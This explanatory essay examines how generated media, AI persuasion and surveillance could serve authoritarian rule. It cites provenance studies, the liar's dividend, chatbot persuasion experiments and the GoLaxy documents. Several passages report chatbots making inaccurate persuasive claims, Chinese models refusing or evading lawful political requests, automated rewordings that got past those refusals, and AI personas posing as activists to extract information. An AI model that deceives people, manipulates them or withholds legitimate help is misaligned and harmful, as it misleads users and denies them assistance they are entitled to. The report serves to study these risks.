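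Platforms also often fail to show users the information they receive about a file's origin. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of them, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105. One reason, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, is that platforms read different kinds of metadata. Since August 2026, laws in California and the European Union have required AI companies to offer a public detector for their own products. Compliance Week reports that seven of 13 companies examined by Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS had no such tool, and that only one of the detectors caught every image from its own company.

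Widespread adoption of provenance records would create a different problem for people who film abuses. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that forgers will have little reason to keep records attached unless viewers treat a missing record as suspicious. But if viewers do that, they will also distrust a genuine video from a protester with an old phone. People do seem to respond to records when they see them. In an experiment reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026), readers found news images more credible when they came with provenance information.

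A government can also use a working system for recording AI edits to discredit genuine footage. Young and colleagues describe how someone could put a real photograph into an AI editing tool, make a trivial change, and obtain an accurate record that AI had altered the image. If a platform shows only a label such as "AI modified", viewers may dismiss the whole scene. Young and colleagues recommend showing which part of the image changed, which would probably defeat this trick for viewers who look.

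### Why recordings keep witnesses honest

The philosopher Regina Rini argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that recordings support our trust in testimony in two ways. They can correct a false statement, as when a police officer denies hitting someone and a video shows the blow. Even when nobody plays them back, recordings also discourage false statements, because people who know an event may have been filmed have a reason to describe it accurately.

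Deepfakes first threaten video's ability to correct false testimony. If an officer can plausibly call a video fake, it no longer settles the dispute. Other officers then learn that a video won't necessarily expose a lie, so they have less reason to tell the truth. People could therefore lose reliable testimony about events that nobody filmed, as well as reliable videos.

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information videos carry. On his account, a video carries information about an event if people are more likely to see the video when the event happened than when it didn't. Deepfakes reduce that difference in likelihood, so viewers learn less from each video, even if they never believe a fake.

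Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that soldiers fired on a crowd last night. If they did, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will see a convincing video of it today. The table uses these invented numbers to show how much she should believe the video. It measures information in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of her new probability to her old one.

| Chance of a convincing video if nobody fired | Chance that soldiers fired, given the video | Information |
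|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 2.3 bits |
| 30% | 43% | 1.1 bits |
| 90% | 20% | 0 bits |

The video looks equally real in all three rows. How much she can learn from it depends on how likely someone would be to fake it, so perfect fakes do little harm if hardly anyone makes them. But she has to guess how likely that is. A government could therefore make genuine footage less convincing just by persuading people that fakes are common.

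She can recover much of the lost information from other videos if they come from independent sources. If each source has a 30 per cent chance of producing a fake, every additional video triples the odds that the soldiers fired, and five would raise her estimate from 20 to 98 per cent. As with repeated tests for plotters, the calculation fails if the sources are not independent, since one forger can make five videos of the same invented massacre from different angles.

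A viewer who cannot tell whether a video is fake would want to know who filmed it. Joshua Habgood-Coote makes a similar point in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), arguing that recordings were never trustworthy simply because a machine made them. People have faked photographs since the nineteenth century, and Stalin's censors removed disgraced officials from pictures by hand. Photographs became useful evidence because newspapers, courts and other photographers had rules about how to make them and punished people who cheated. On this view, deepfakes are mainly a social problem, which societies can manage as they managed earlier kinds of forgery.

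Habgood-Coote is probably right about why people trusted photographs. His argument is reassuring for a country with independent newspapers and courts, but much less so for a dictatorship, where the government has often closed or captured them. Recordings matter most in a dictatorship because strangers can believe them without trusting the state broadcaster. If people must instead judge a video by its source, they need independent sources, and the government may have jailed them.

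Some sources would remain, such as exile news sites, foreign broadcasters and friends. A video of an event is still good evidence to someone who gets it from a cousin who was there. But if the video spreads to a million people, hardly any of them will know the cousin, so they won't have that reason to trust it.

### The liar's dividend

A guilty person caught on camera can benefit from deepfakes without making one, by calling the recording fake. The public finds this plausible because it knows that fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron (2019) named this benefit the liar's dividend in their article *Deep Fakes* and pointed out that it grows as people learn more about deepfakes. Campaigns that warn people to be careful may therefore help liars, and the fall in trust that Müller and Choong measured is roughly what Chesney and Citron would have predicted.

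The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, first published online in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024. In five survey experiments, they told more than 15,000 American adults about real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In some versions, the politician said nobody could know what was true any more, and in others he blamed his opponents and appealed to his supporters.

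Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, including among people from other parties, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked when participants had read about the scandal but had little effect when participants had seen a video of it. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media.

The failure of politicians' denials against video is an important objection to the whole argument, because it suggests that people keep believing what they see. That may not last, since the experiments took place before any of the generators in *DF26* existed, when blaming AI for a video was a much less plausible excuse. A new experiment with today's fakes would be more informative. American politicians also face opponents and journalists who can contradict them, so a dictator's denials might work better than theirs. But they might work worse, since many of his subjects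 already assume that he lies.

Officials have started to dismiss unwelcome footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, the United States published footage of its forces destroying a speedboat. It said that the boat had come from Venezuela and that the attack had killed 11 people. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, suggested that the video was AI-generated, citing an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot. Initial checks by Reuters found no sign of manipulation, and Venezuelan officials later condemned the killings as real. The denial didn't last, but it shows how easily an official can present a chatbot's guess as technical evidence.

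That same week, a video circulated of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. President Trump said it was probably AI, although his press team had already indicated to reporters that the video was genuine and showed a contractor at work. Trump added that if something really bad happened, he might have to blame AI. The incident was minor, but his remark describes the liar's dividend quite precisely.

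Young and colleagues also see AI detection results being used more often to dismiss authentic content. They cite a January 2026 article in *The Atlantic* by the researcher Mahsa Alimardani on how doubt became a weapon in Iran. These cases show that governments see some value in calling real footage fake, but not how many people believed the denials or whether anyone stayed at home because of them.

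### Does a dictator want people to doubt everything?

Doubt can protect a ruler even if nobody believes him. The woman in the example gives the video of the shooting a 43 per cent chance of being genuine. Suppose she would join a protest only if she were at least 75 per cent sure, and that most people in the city are like her. They all stay at home, though none of them trusts the government and most of them might have gone out if the same video had appeared ten years earlier. Even if her cousin filmed the shooting and she is certain it happened, she may expect strangers to dismiss the video and leave her in the square with only a few others.

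Governments could hide massacres before this technology existed. In 1962, Soviet forces shot dead more than 20 people during a strike in the city of Novocherkassk, and the authorities kept it out of the news for more than 25 years. Phone cameras made such killings much harder to hide. Generated media could give governments back part of that advantage by reducing the damage when a video gets out.

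General doubt also hurts a ruler, because people stop believing his recordings too. Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. His government released a video of his New Year's address, in which he looked so odd that some of his opponents called it a deepfake. Soldiers attempted a coup a week later and cited the address as a sign that he was unfit to rule. Later analysis found no evidence of forgery. Bongo was ill, so the soldiers might have acted anyway, but the video that should have reassured people made things worse.

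Widespread doubt about recordings is a bigger problem for a ruler who needs people to believe him as well as obey than for one who needs only obedience. People who think every recording is fake may not protest, but they won't accept the ruler's account of the world either. A government therefore can't fully pursue both doubt in recordings and belief in its own account with the same audience.

A ruler would benefit most if people doubted everyone's recordings except his. He could try to achieve this by controlling the list of trusted signers, so that recordings from state television pass the check and those from a protester's phone don't. He could also require everyone else to sign what they record, which would help the police find them. The list might convince people who have no other way to check a claim, but it would work less well on people who already distrust the government, since they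 would have little reason to trust its list.

Doubt about recordings should most help a government hide events that few people saw, such as a shooting in a distant town or torture in a prison. It does much less to hide what people experience for themselves. People who find the shops empty don't need a recording to know there is a shortage, and a government that wants them to blame someone else for it has to persuade them.

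## How AI could shape what a population believes

A government that wants people to blame someone else for a bread shortage could use AI in three ways. It could bury complaints about the shortage under posts on other subjects, have chatbots argue with people one at a time, or control the answers people get when they ask a chatbot why there is no bread. Researchers have tested the second method far more than the others, but the third may be the most useful to a dictator.

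### Burying unwelcome news

Molly Roberts calls the first method flooding. The Chinese government sometimes publishes large amounts of distracting material, especially in a crisis, so that people see less about the crisis itself. This can work even if nobody believes the material. In her book *Censored*, Roberts argued that censorship often works in a similar way, because many people give up when information takes effort to find, even if a determined person could still get it.

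People, often government officials, used to write China's distracting posts, and critics nicknamed them the 50 cent army. AI makes this much cheaper. Suppose people in a city post 5,000 messages in a day about a bank that has stopped paying out, and the government adds 95,000 about a football match. Someone who reads 100 of these posts at random will see roughly five about the bank. If a person can write a post every two minutes, the government needs about 400 people working an eight-hour day. An AI model that costs $25 per million tokens could write the same number of posts, each 50 words long, for about $160.

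The flood would mostly affect people with a passing interest, who might otherwise have read enough to become angry on behalf of the bank's customers. The customers themselves already know they can't get their money, so it wouldn't fool them. Jennifer Pan told Truex that AI is cutting the cost of producing information to zero while people's attention remains limited. Flooding works because attention is limited, although this also makes it harder for a government to persuade people.

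### Crowds of invented citizens

Fake posts are more useful to a government if they seem to come from many ordinary people who agree with each other. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes how AI could run such a crowd. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts tended to repeat themselves, which made them easier to detect.

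Most of the article is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues expect that one operator could run thousands of these characters, test millions of small variations of a message, and make a fringe opinion look like a majority view. The same characters could drive journalists and dissidents out of public life with abuse that looks spontaneous. Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" and don't document a full swarm in operation.

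Observed uses have been more modest so far. Deepfakes and invented news outlets appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The best-measured case is Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI could have written the posts faster, but the campaign would still have needed to reach far more users.

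A swarm of fake accounts could help a dictator without changing anyone's private opinion. Thousands of fake supporters could make real opponents believe they are nearly alone, which in Kuran's model gives them more reason to keep pretending to support the regime. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms constantly scan for coordinated accounts and let outsiders audit the results, but that is little help when the platform answers to the government running the accounts.

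People may learn to ignore such crowds. Pan notes that social media users already respond to many posts by asking whether they are AI. But people would also suspect real critics, which would probably hurt the critics more than the government, because critics need to find each other.

### What a conversation can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also published in *Science*) reports the largest persuasion experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to move participants towards a position the researchers had chosen, and participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then compared their ratings with those of people who hadn't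 had a persuasive conversation.

Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points, about 50 per cent more than a 200-word message from the same model. Among people who had talked to another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's own values. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it just to be persuasive.

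The models' claims were often inaccurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at first. They also estimated that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But inaccuracy didn't seem to be what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

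Personalisation helped surprisingly little, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. The models sometimes knew a participant's opinion and the reasons for it, and some were also trained on details such as age and party. A police file, though, would contain far more personal information.

A government wouldn't need the best model either. The researchers had a small version of Llama 3.1 draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

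*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on the same 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political subject.

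| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who had practised against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. They were about as likely to think their partner had made things up when few of the claims were false as when many were.

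Most of the effect later disappeared. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, the AI persuaded people to give 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity, and professional canvassers persuaded them to give 7p more, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision several months later.

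Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that chatbots were also more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state university fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The comparison is a little unfair because the video lasted a minute at most. They also found that telling GPT-4.1 to use information made it considerably less persuasive, so the best strategy in the *Science* experiments may not be best for every model.

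### Why the elections of 2024 went ahead much as usual

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They doubted that it would matter much if AI made false stories more numerous, more convincing or more personal. Polish isn't always an advantage, since a propagandist may want a video to look like the work of an amateur. A propagandist who generates a personal message still has to find the right person and deliver it, and most recipients then ignore it.

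The 2024 elections mostly supported them. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed the results of the elections it studied, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) reviewed the evidence from that year and concluded that traditional sources of influence had mattered much more than AI.

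These findings are good evidence against the prediction that deepfakes would soon wreck elections. They are weaker evidence about persuasive chatbots, which few campaigns were using in 2024. By 2026, campaigns were reportedly using AI to text with voters. *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that millions of people were using chatbots to look up or create information about elections. Neither report measures whether this changed anyone's vote.

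Chatbots can shift opinions substantially in experiments but have little effect on elections if few voters talk to them. If a campaign persuades one voter in 100 to have a 14-minute conversation with its chatbot, and each of these voters moves by 13 points, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. Ten months later, the average shift is about 0.02 points. The experiments paid their participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such long conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere.

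Pan's second reason for doubting that the effects will appear in real elections is that every party will have the same tools. If one side's chatbot moves a voter 13 points one way and the other side's moves her 13 points back, she ends up where she started.

### When nobody else may argue back

A dictatorship can remove Pan's second obstacle by banning the opposition, and much of the first by making attention compulsory. For example, it could require every pupil and civil servant to talk to an official chatbot for 15 minutes a day. It could also stop journalists from correcting the chatbot's false claims, which participants in the experiments couldn't spot on their own. Censorship might also help by keeping people uninformed, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

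Banning rivals might also make persuasion last longer, depending on why the effects faded. If participants returned to their earlier views because they heard the other side from friends and newspapers, then people in a closed country should do so less. If they forgot what the chatbot had told them, censorship won't help, and the government will have to keep repeating the message. The follow-up surveys don't show which explanation is right.

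But the experiments had an advantage that a dictator would lack. Participants were talking to a stranger and didn't know whether it was a person or an AI. A civil servant who talks to a government chatbot knows who runs it and what it wants her to think. Truex believes that Chinese readers treat the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in this way: they know it is propaganda and allow for the bias. (He bases this partly on a study of his own that he never published.)

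She would also have good reason to pretend. In the experiments, an answer of 80 out of 100 probably meant that someone more or less agreed. In a compulsory conversation that the police might read, people would give the safe answer whatever they thought. The official records would then list millions of successful conversions, and the ruler would have no idea how many were genuine. A more persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't solve the dictator's dilemma.

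### Who controls the answers

People are probably less defensive about information they asked for. Someone who asks why bread is scarce, or whether a rumour is true, is already paying attention and may not have an opinion yet. A government that controls the answer doesn't need to get their attention and may not need to change their mind.

Roberts thinks AI has made this kind of control easier by centralising information again. Social media let almost anyone publish, but a few companies make the best chatbots, and many people now rely on these for answers, much as they once relied on a few television channels. China can block ChatGPT and regulate the models that remain. Some people will evade the block, but Roberts expects most to use what is available, such as DeepSeek. Pan says the government sets the rules and leaves companies to apply them, as it did with social media, and that the regulator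 regularly publishes the corrections it has demanded.

The best evidence on how these restrictions work comes from *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers sent ten models 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the place names and the word for the government.

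| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 37% | 22% | 22% |

In one case, the Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers made the same request for a Chinese city, Kimi declined to help and recommended official channels.

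The Chinese models also refused more often when a request involved organising other people. They refused 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion and 60 per cent of requests to mobilise people. Even when government supporters asked for help organising a campaign, the models refused 54 per cent of the time. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that might bring people together. A ruler who wants to prevent protests has reason to oppose any gathering he didn't organise, including one held by his supporters.

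The models applied this distinction crudely. They refused 42 per cent of requests to criticise the government that involved no organising, although three of the four Chinese models could correctly identify about 95 per cent of such requests as harmless in that respect. These refusals may work against the government, because it learns what people are angry about from the criticism it tolerates.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that Chinese law caused these refusals. Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and safety methods, and the American models were more cautious about China too. A broader comparison of political and non-political requests showed no statistically clear difference between the two groups of models. There is much stronger evidence that changing only the country in a request changes the answer.

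The pattern was weaker in Chinese, the language most relevant to people in China. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country fell from 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese, partly because the models more often gave evasive answers instead of refusing. They gave heavily qualified answers or sent people to official channels in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. Users may not realise that such answers are a form of censorship.

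Determined users could often get round the refusals. In a separate test with other political requests, software that tried up to 64 rewordings got the Chinese models to answer about three quarters of the English requests they had first refused. Most people won't try 64 times, so Roberts's point about effort applies here. Pan is more hopeful about open-weight Chinese models because people can remove some of the restrictions.

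When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. A slanted answer, such as one that a model has learned from state media, is harder to notice. Pan worries most that people will use a few models both to write and to learn about the world. Whoever controls those models would then influence both what information is available and how people interpret it. But slanted answers, like other propaganda, will have trouble overriding what people see for themselves. A chatbot can blame foreign speculators for a bread shortage, but it will have trouble convincing people queuing for bread that there is no shortage.

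### Could AI brainwash most people?

Amodei thinks an AI companion far more powerful than today's would, over months or years, probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". A ruler could use such companions to keep people loyal even under repression that would make most populations rebel. As evidence, he cites the strong effects today's models already have on some people, such as those who form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while using them.

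The experiments give little support to the forecast. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that even the most persuasive model they could project would move opponents by about 27 points on ordinary policy questions, measured straight after the conversation. Turning a committed opponent of a dictatorship into a loyal supporter would take a much larger shift on a subject she cares about far more. Bigger models don't seem to close the gap quickly, since the researchers predicted that 100 times as much computing power would add only about 3 points.

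Repeated conversations could shift a person's beliefs further than a single one. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 13 points, and 40 per cent of the effect remains after each month. If the person has one conversation a month and the effects add up, the total shift, measured just after each conversation, levels off at about 22 points. Daily conversations could produce a much larger shift, or the later ones could have almost no effect because the person has already heard the arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

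The experiments also didn't test the kind of long relationship with an AI that Amodei describes. No participant spent years confiding in a chatbot that remembered their divorce and helped them find a job. People trust old friends more than strangers, so such a companion might have more influence than a stranger could gain with any amount of information. Personalisation helped only a little in the experiments, but that is weak evidence against this possibility, because knowing someone's age and party is very different from having their trust.

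The examples of attachment and delusion show that chatbots can have a powerful effect on some people, but not that they could have it on most people, or that a ruler could choose what those affected end up believing. Amodei's forecast is possible, especially for models much better than today's, but so far it rests mostly on extrapolation.

His argument that people would need comparably powerful AI to resist such propaganda is stronger, since a government could deny them that AI by banning rival chatbots.

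A dictator might not need to convert many people, though. In Granovetter's example, a riot stopped because one person would join only after two others had, rather than one. Propaganda that made people with mild objections slightly more doubtful could stop a protest in the same way, without changing the minds of the government's firmest opponents. A government's ability to find the people whose small changes of mind matter most depends on how much it knows about them.

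## What surveillance and generated media add to each other

A government that reads people's messages might find the one person a protest depends on, send her something that makes her hesitate, and then check whether it worked. Truex described a similar scenario to Roberts and Pan, in which a government knew him well enough to calm him down just before a protest. Pan expected this to happen. Roberts said research on targeted messages hadn't found large effects so far, but targeting might still matter for a few important people.

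The idea is that the government uses personal data to choose a target and a message, delivers the message with generated media, watches how the target reacts, and revises the message. If this loop works, surveillance and generated media do more together than separately.

### Following one organiser

If a hospital in a Chinese city stopped paying its staff, a nurse there might start a group chat to plan a protest at the gates.

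The hospital's monitoring software detects angry posts and shows that most of the replies go to her. Monitoring like this is routine in China. According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), the central government made official bodies at every level responsible in 2016 for responding quickly to online anger. Police, courts and hospitals now buy software that tracks what people say about them and warns them when criticism spreads. Many of the companies selling it also offer tools for steering the discussion, such as apps that give human commenters talking points and track their posts.

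Next, someone profiles the nurse and finds that she rents her flat from the hospital. An account posing as a nurse from another ward warns her that last year's protesters lost their homes. Her colleagues receive a forged screenshot that seems to show her taking money from abroad.

Chinese police have reportedly done similar things, mostly by hand. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish reports on "cyber special operations" against critics. The reports covered profiling targets, posting through thousands of accounts (many of them fake), and making false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. OpenAI could not confirm all the reports' claims, but it found online posts that matched several of them.

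The government then checks the result and finds that the nurse is writing less and six colleagues have left the chat. In the operations OpenAI describes, the measurements were cruder. One report counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. Others noted that dissidents had lost followers or gone quiet. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone reading a target's private messages to find out which post had worked.

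Finally, if the warning about the flat worked better than the screenshot, the nurse gets more warnings. The evidence for this step is the weakest. The same operation seems to have replaced a clumsy Japanese hashtag with a more idiomatic one, although none of the videos OpenAI found with either hashtag had more than four views. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that another group planned to try out different topics, formats and audiences on Facebook, as any advertising agency would.

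People have therefore carried out or planned every step of the loop, but nobody has documented software taking one person through all four.

### The GoLaxy documents

The closest thing to a blueprint for such software comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. Someone, apparently an employee angry about pay, leaked 399 pages of its internal documents. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University made them public in 2025.

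GoLaxy's "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, has four parts that nearly match the loop. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the system tracks political events and opinion, identifies targets, generates content for them, and distributes it through fake accounts. GoLaxy claimed to have sorted through 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users around the time of the national security law and found about 3,000 key people. GoLaxy also held about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, roughly one per inhabitant, and planned to sort prominent Taiwanese into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals.

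Goldstein and Benson think the system is already in use. They write in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay republished by The Salt Lake Tribune, that "the line between surveillance and persuasion is disappearing, fast." But they acknowledge that the documents contain no examples of the tailored conversations. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) says it is unclear whether GoLaxy ever used GoPro to generate and send targeted propaganda automatically. GoLaxy denies having built a bot network or profiling tools.

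The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and whom it collected data on. They are much weaker evidence that the system worked, because the description of GoPro comes from what looks like a sales pitch to the Academy's leaders. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so GoLaxy may since have developed the capabilities it promised.

GoLaxy's main difficulty was creating fake users that could last on Western platforms, where each one needed its own device and a believable routine. Doublethink Lab, the Taiwanese research group that analysed the documents, could confidently link only four accounts to the company. A government could probably do more at home, where it controls the platforms and can delete posts as well as argue with them. But Ohlberg finds that even there, most systems still depend on human operators and that fully automated ones seem to be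 largely in testing.

It is also unclear how much a detailed file helps with persuasion, since personal details added very little in the chatbot experiments. A file should be more useful for intimidation, because knowing who owns the nurse's flat makes it much easier to frighten her.

### Forged evidence and false friends

Late in 2025, former neighbours of Carmen Lau, an exiled Hong Kong activist, received letters supposedly from her at their homes in Maidenhead, England. The letters contained faked images of her as a sex worker, according to The Guardian's *Sexually explicit letters about exiled Hong Kong activists* (2025). Whoever sent them needed a picture of Lau, which anyone could find, but also had to do some research to get the neighbours' addresses.

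Another exile, Ted Hui, was targeted with similar images in Australia. Police there and in Britain could not trace the images' origin. Human Rights Watch (2025) points to a 2024 case in which investigators traced threatening and sexual posts about a Chinese critic's 16-year-old daughter to China's security agencies. That case makes official involvement in the letters plausible but doesn't prove it.

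Ron Deibert, who directs Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that investigates digital attacks on activists, told a parliamentary committee in *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (2026) that governments build files on exiles from hacked phones, advertising data and other sources, and can use them to personalise harassment. AI tools can now add a plausible video of the target within seconds. Many of the victims his group interviewed had withdrawn from other exiles, and some no longer knew which apps were safe. The interviews covered digital harassment in general, so they can't show how much AI adds. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) warns that it is often hard to tell whether AI played any part in such cases, so it mixes real examples with hypothetical ones.

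Much of this forgery doesn't need AI. In 2023, fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, spread across the Chinese internet. The user whom OpenAI banned attributed them to the police operation.

Forgers can also try to fool the people or software that moderate a platform. The same user suggested that operators had used AI-generated screenshots to support false complaints about a critic. In another case, operators forged papers from an American county court to get a platform to remove content, though they didn't complete the attempt. A moderator with thousands of complaints to process may be easier to fool than someone who knows the victim.

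Governments in democracies can fake images of their critics too. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church. The altered version showed her in tears, but her expression was neutral in the original, which the homeland security secretary had posted that morning, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. Fortune (2026) reported that Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day. People could check the fake against the original photograph and her video. Checking a fake image of a prisoner would be much harder in a country where only the police had filmed the arrest.

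Generated characters can also collect information. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reports that US police departments near the Mexican border are paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for a product called Overwatch. It uses AI personas to talk to suspected traffickers, but also to political activists and "college protesters". 404 Media calls the technology unproven.

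If it worked, it would help the police investigate people whose messages could point to a plot or have a harmless explanation. In one conversation, the nurse's new friend from the other ward could ask her what she is planning and who else is coming, and encourage her to give up. The Stasi needed a human informer for this, but software could befriend thousands of people at once.

### Chatbots that listen

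A government doesn't have to disguise a chatbot as a friend if people already confide in it. Suppose the nurse asks one whether her employer can legally withhold her pay, then what happens to people who protest without a permit, and then how to contact a foreign journalist. Within ten minutes, she has revealed a plan she would never post online. The company that runs the chatbot records her questions and controls the answers, so it could try to discourage her and then judge from her next question whether that worked.

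The police user is the best evidence that people are this careless. This person mostly wanted help with editing, but OpenAI learned about the operation's targets, its methods and its claimed staff of 300 in one province. If someone in that line of work will tell a foreign company this much, most nurses will probably tell a domestic one more than they should.

OpenAI closed the account and published what it had learned. It would be technically easy for a company in a dictatorship to pass the nurse's questions to the police, but there is little public evidence yet of a government searching chatbot conversations for dissent on a large scale.

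Censorship makes chatbots less useful for surveillance. Chinese models often refuse political requests, which ends the conversation just as it becomes informative. Police would learn more from a chatbot that discussed protests freely, but it might also give people good advice about protesting. Arrests would also limit what police could learn, because once people heard that someone had gone to prison over a question to a chatbot, they would ask only about safe subjects such as recipes and homework.

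### Rules that identify the forger

Governments have good reasons to regulate deepfakes, and some of the rules also help them watch people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that China's rules on AI-generated video and speech, and on generative AI services, include identity verification. The rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require services to check who their users are, for example through a phone number or identity card.

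A woman who finds her face in a pornographic deepfake would want the police to be able to trace its maker, and records of AI users' identities help them do that. But the same records can identify someone who made a satirical video of the president. They also make chatbots more useful for surveillance, because the police don't have to work out who asked a question. The law requires users to be identified, so this link between surveillance and generated media clearly exists, but how often the police use it against critics is much less clear.

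Someone who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the check when making a video, but still has to post it through an account that the authorities can usually trace. Governments could fight fakes without identifying everyone, for instance by using provenance records that show which camera or program made a file but not who used it.

### How each technology can spoil the other

Generated text can make it harder for a government to read public opinion. Suppose people in the nurse's city write 5,000 posts about the unpaid wages, of which 4,000 are angry, and the propaganda department generates 20,000 cheerful ones. An analyst who can't tell the real posts from the generated ones would find that 16 per cent are angry, when the true figure is 80 per cent.

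The department could give the analyst a list of its fake accounts. If the list covered 95 per cent of the fake posts, the analyst's figure would rise to 67 per cent, which is close enough to cause alarm. But Chinese agencies buy these services from many competing companies, and a local official who wants the city to look calm has little reason to share the list. Pan doesn't know whether AI will make it cheaper or more expensive for governments to find what matters, because the same models that sort the information also produce more of it. Identity checks should help with public posts, and phone location data is harder to distort with fake text.

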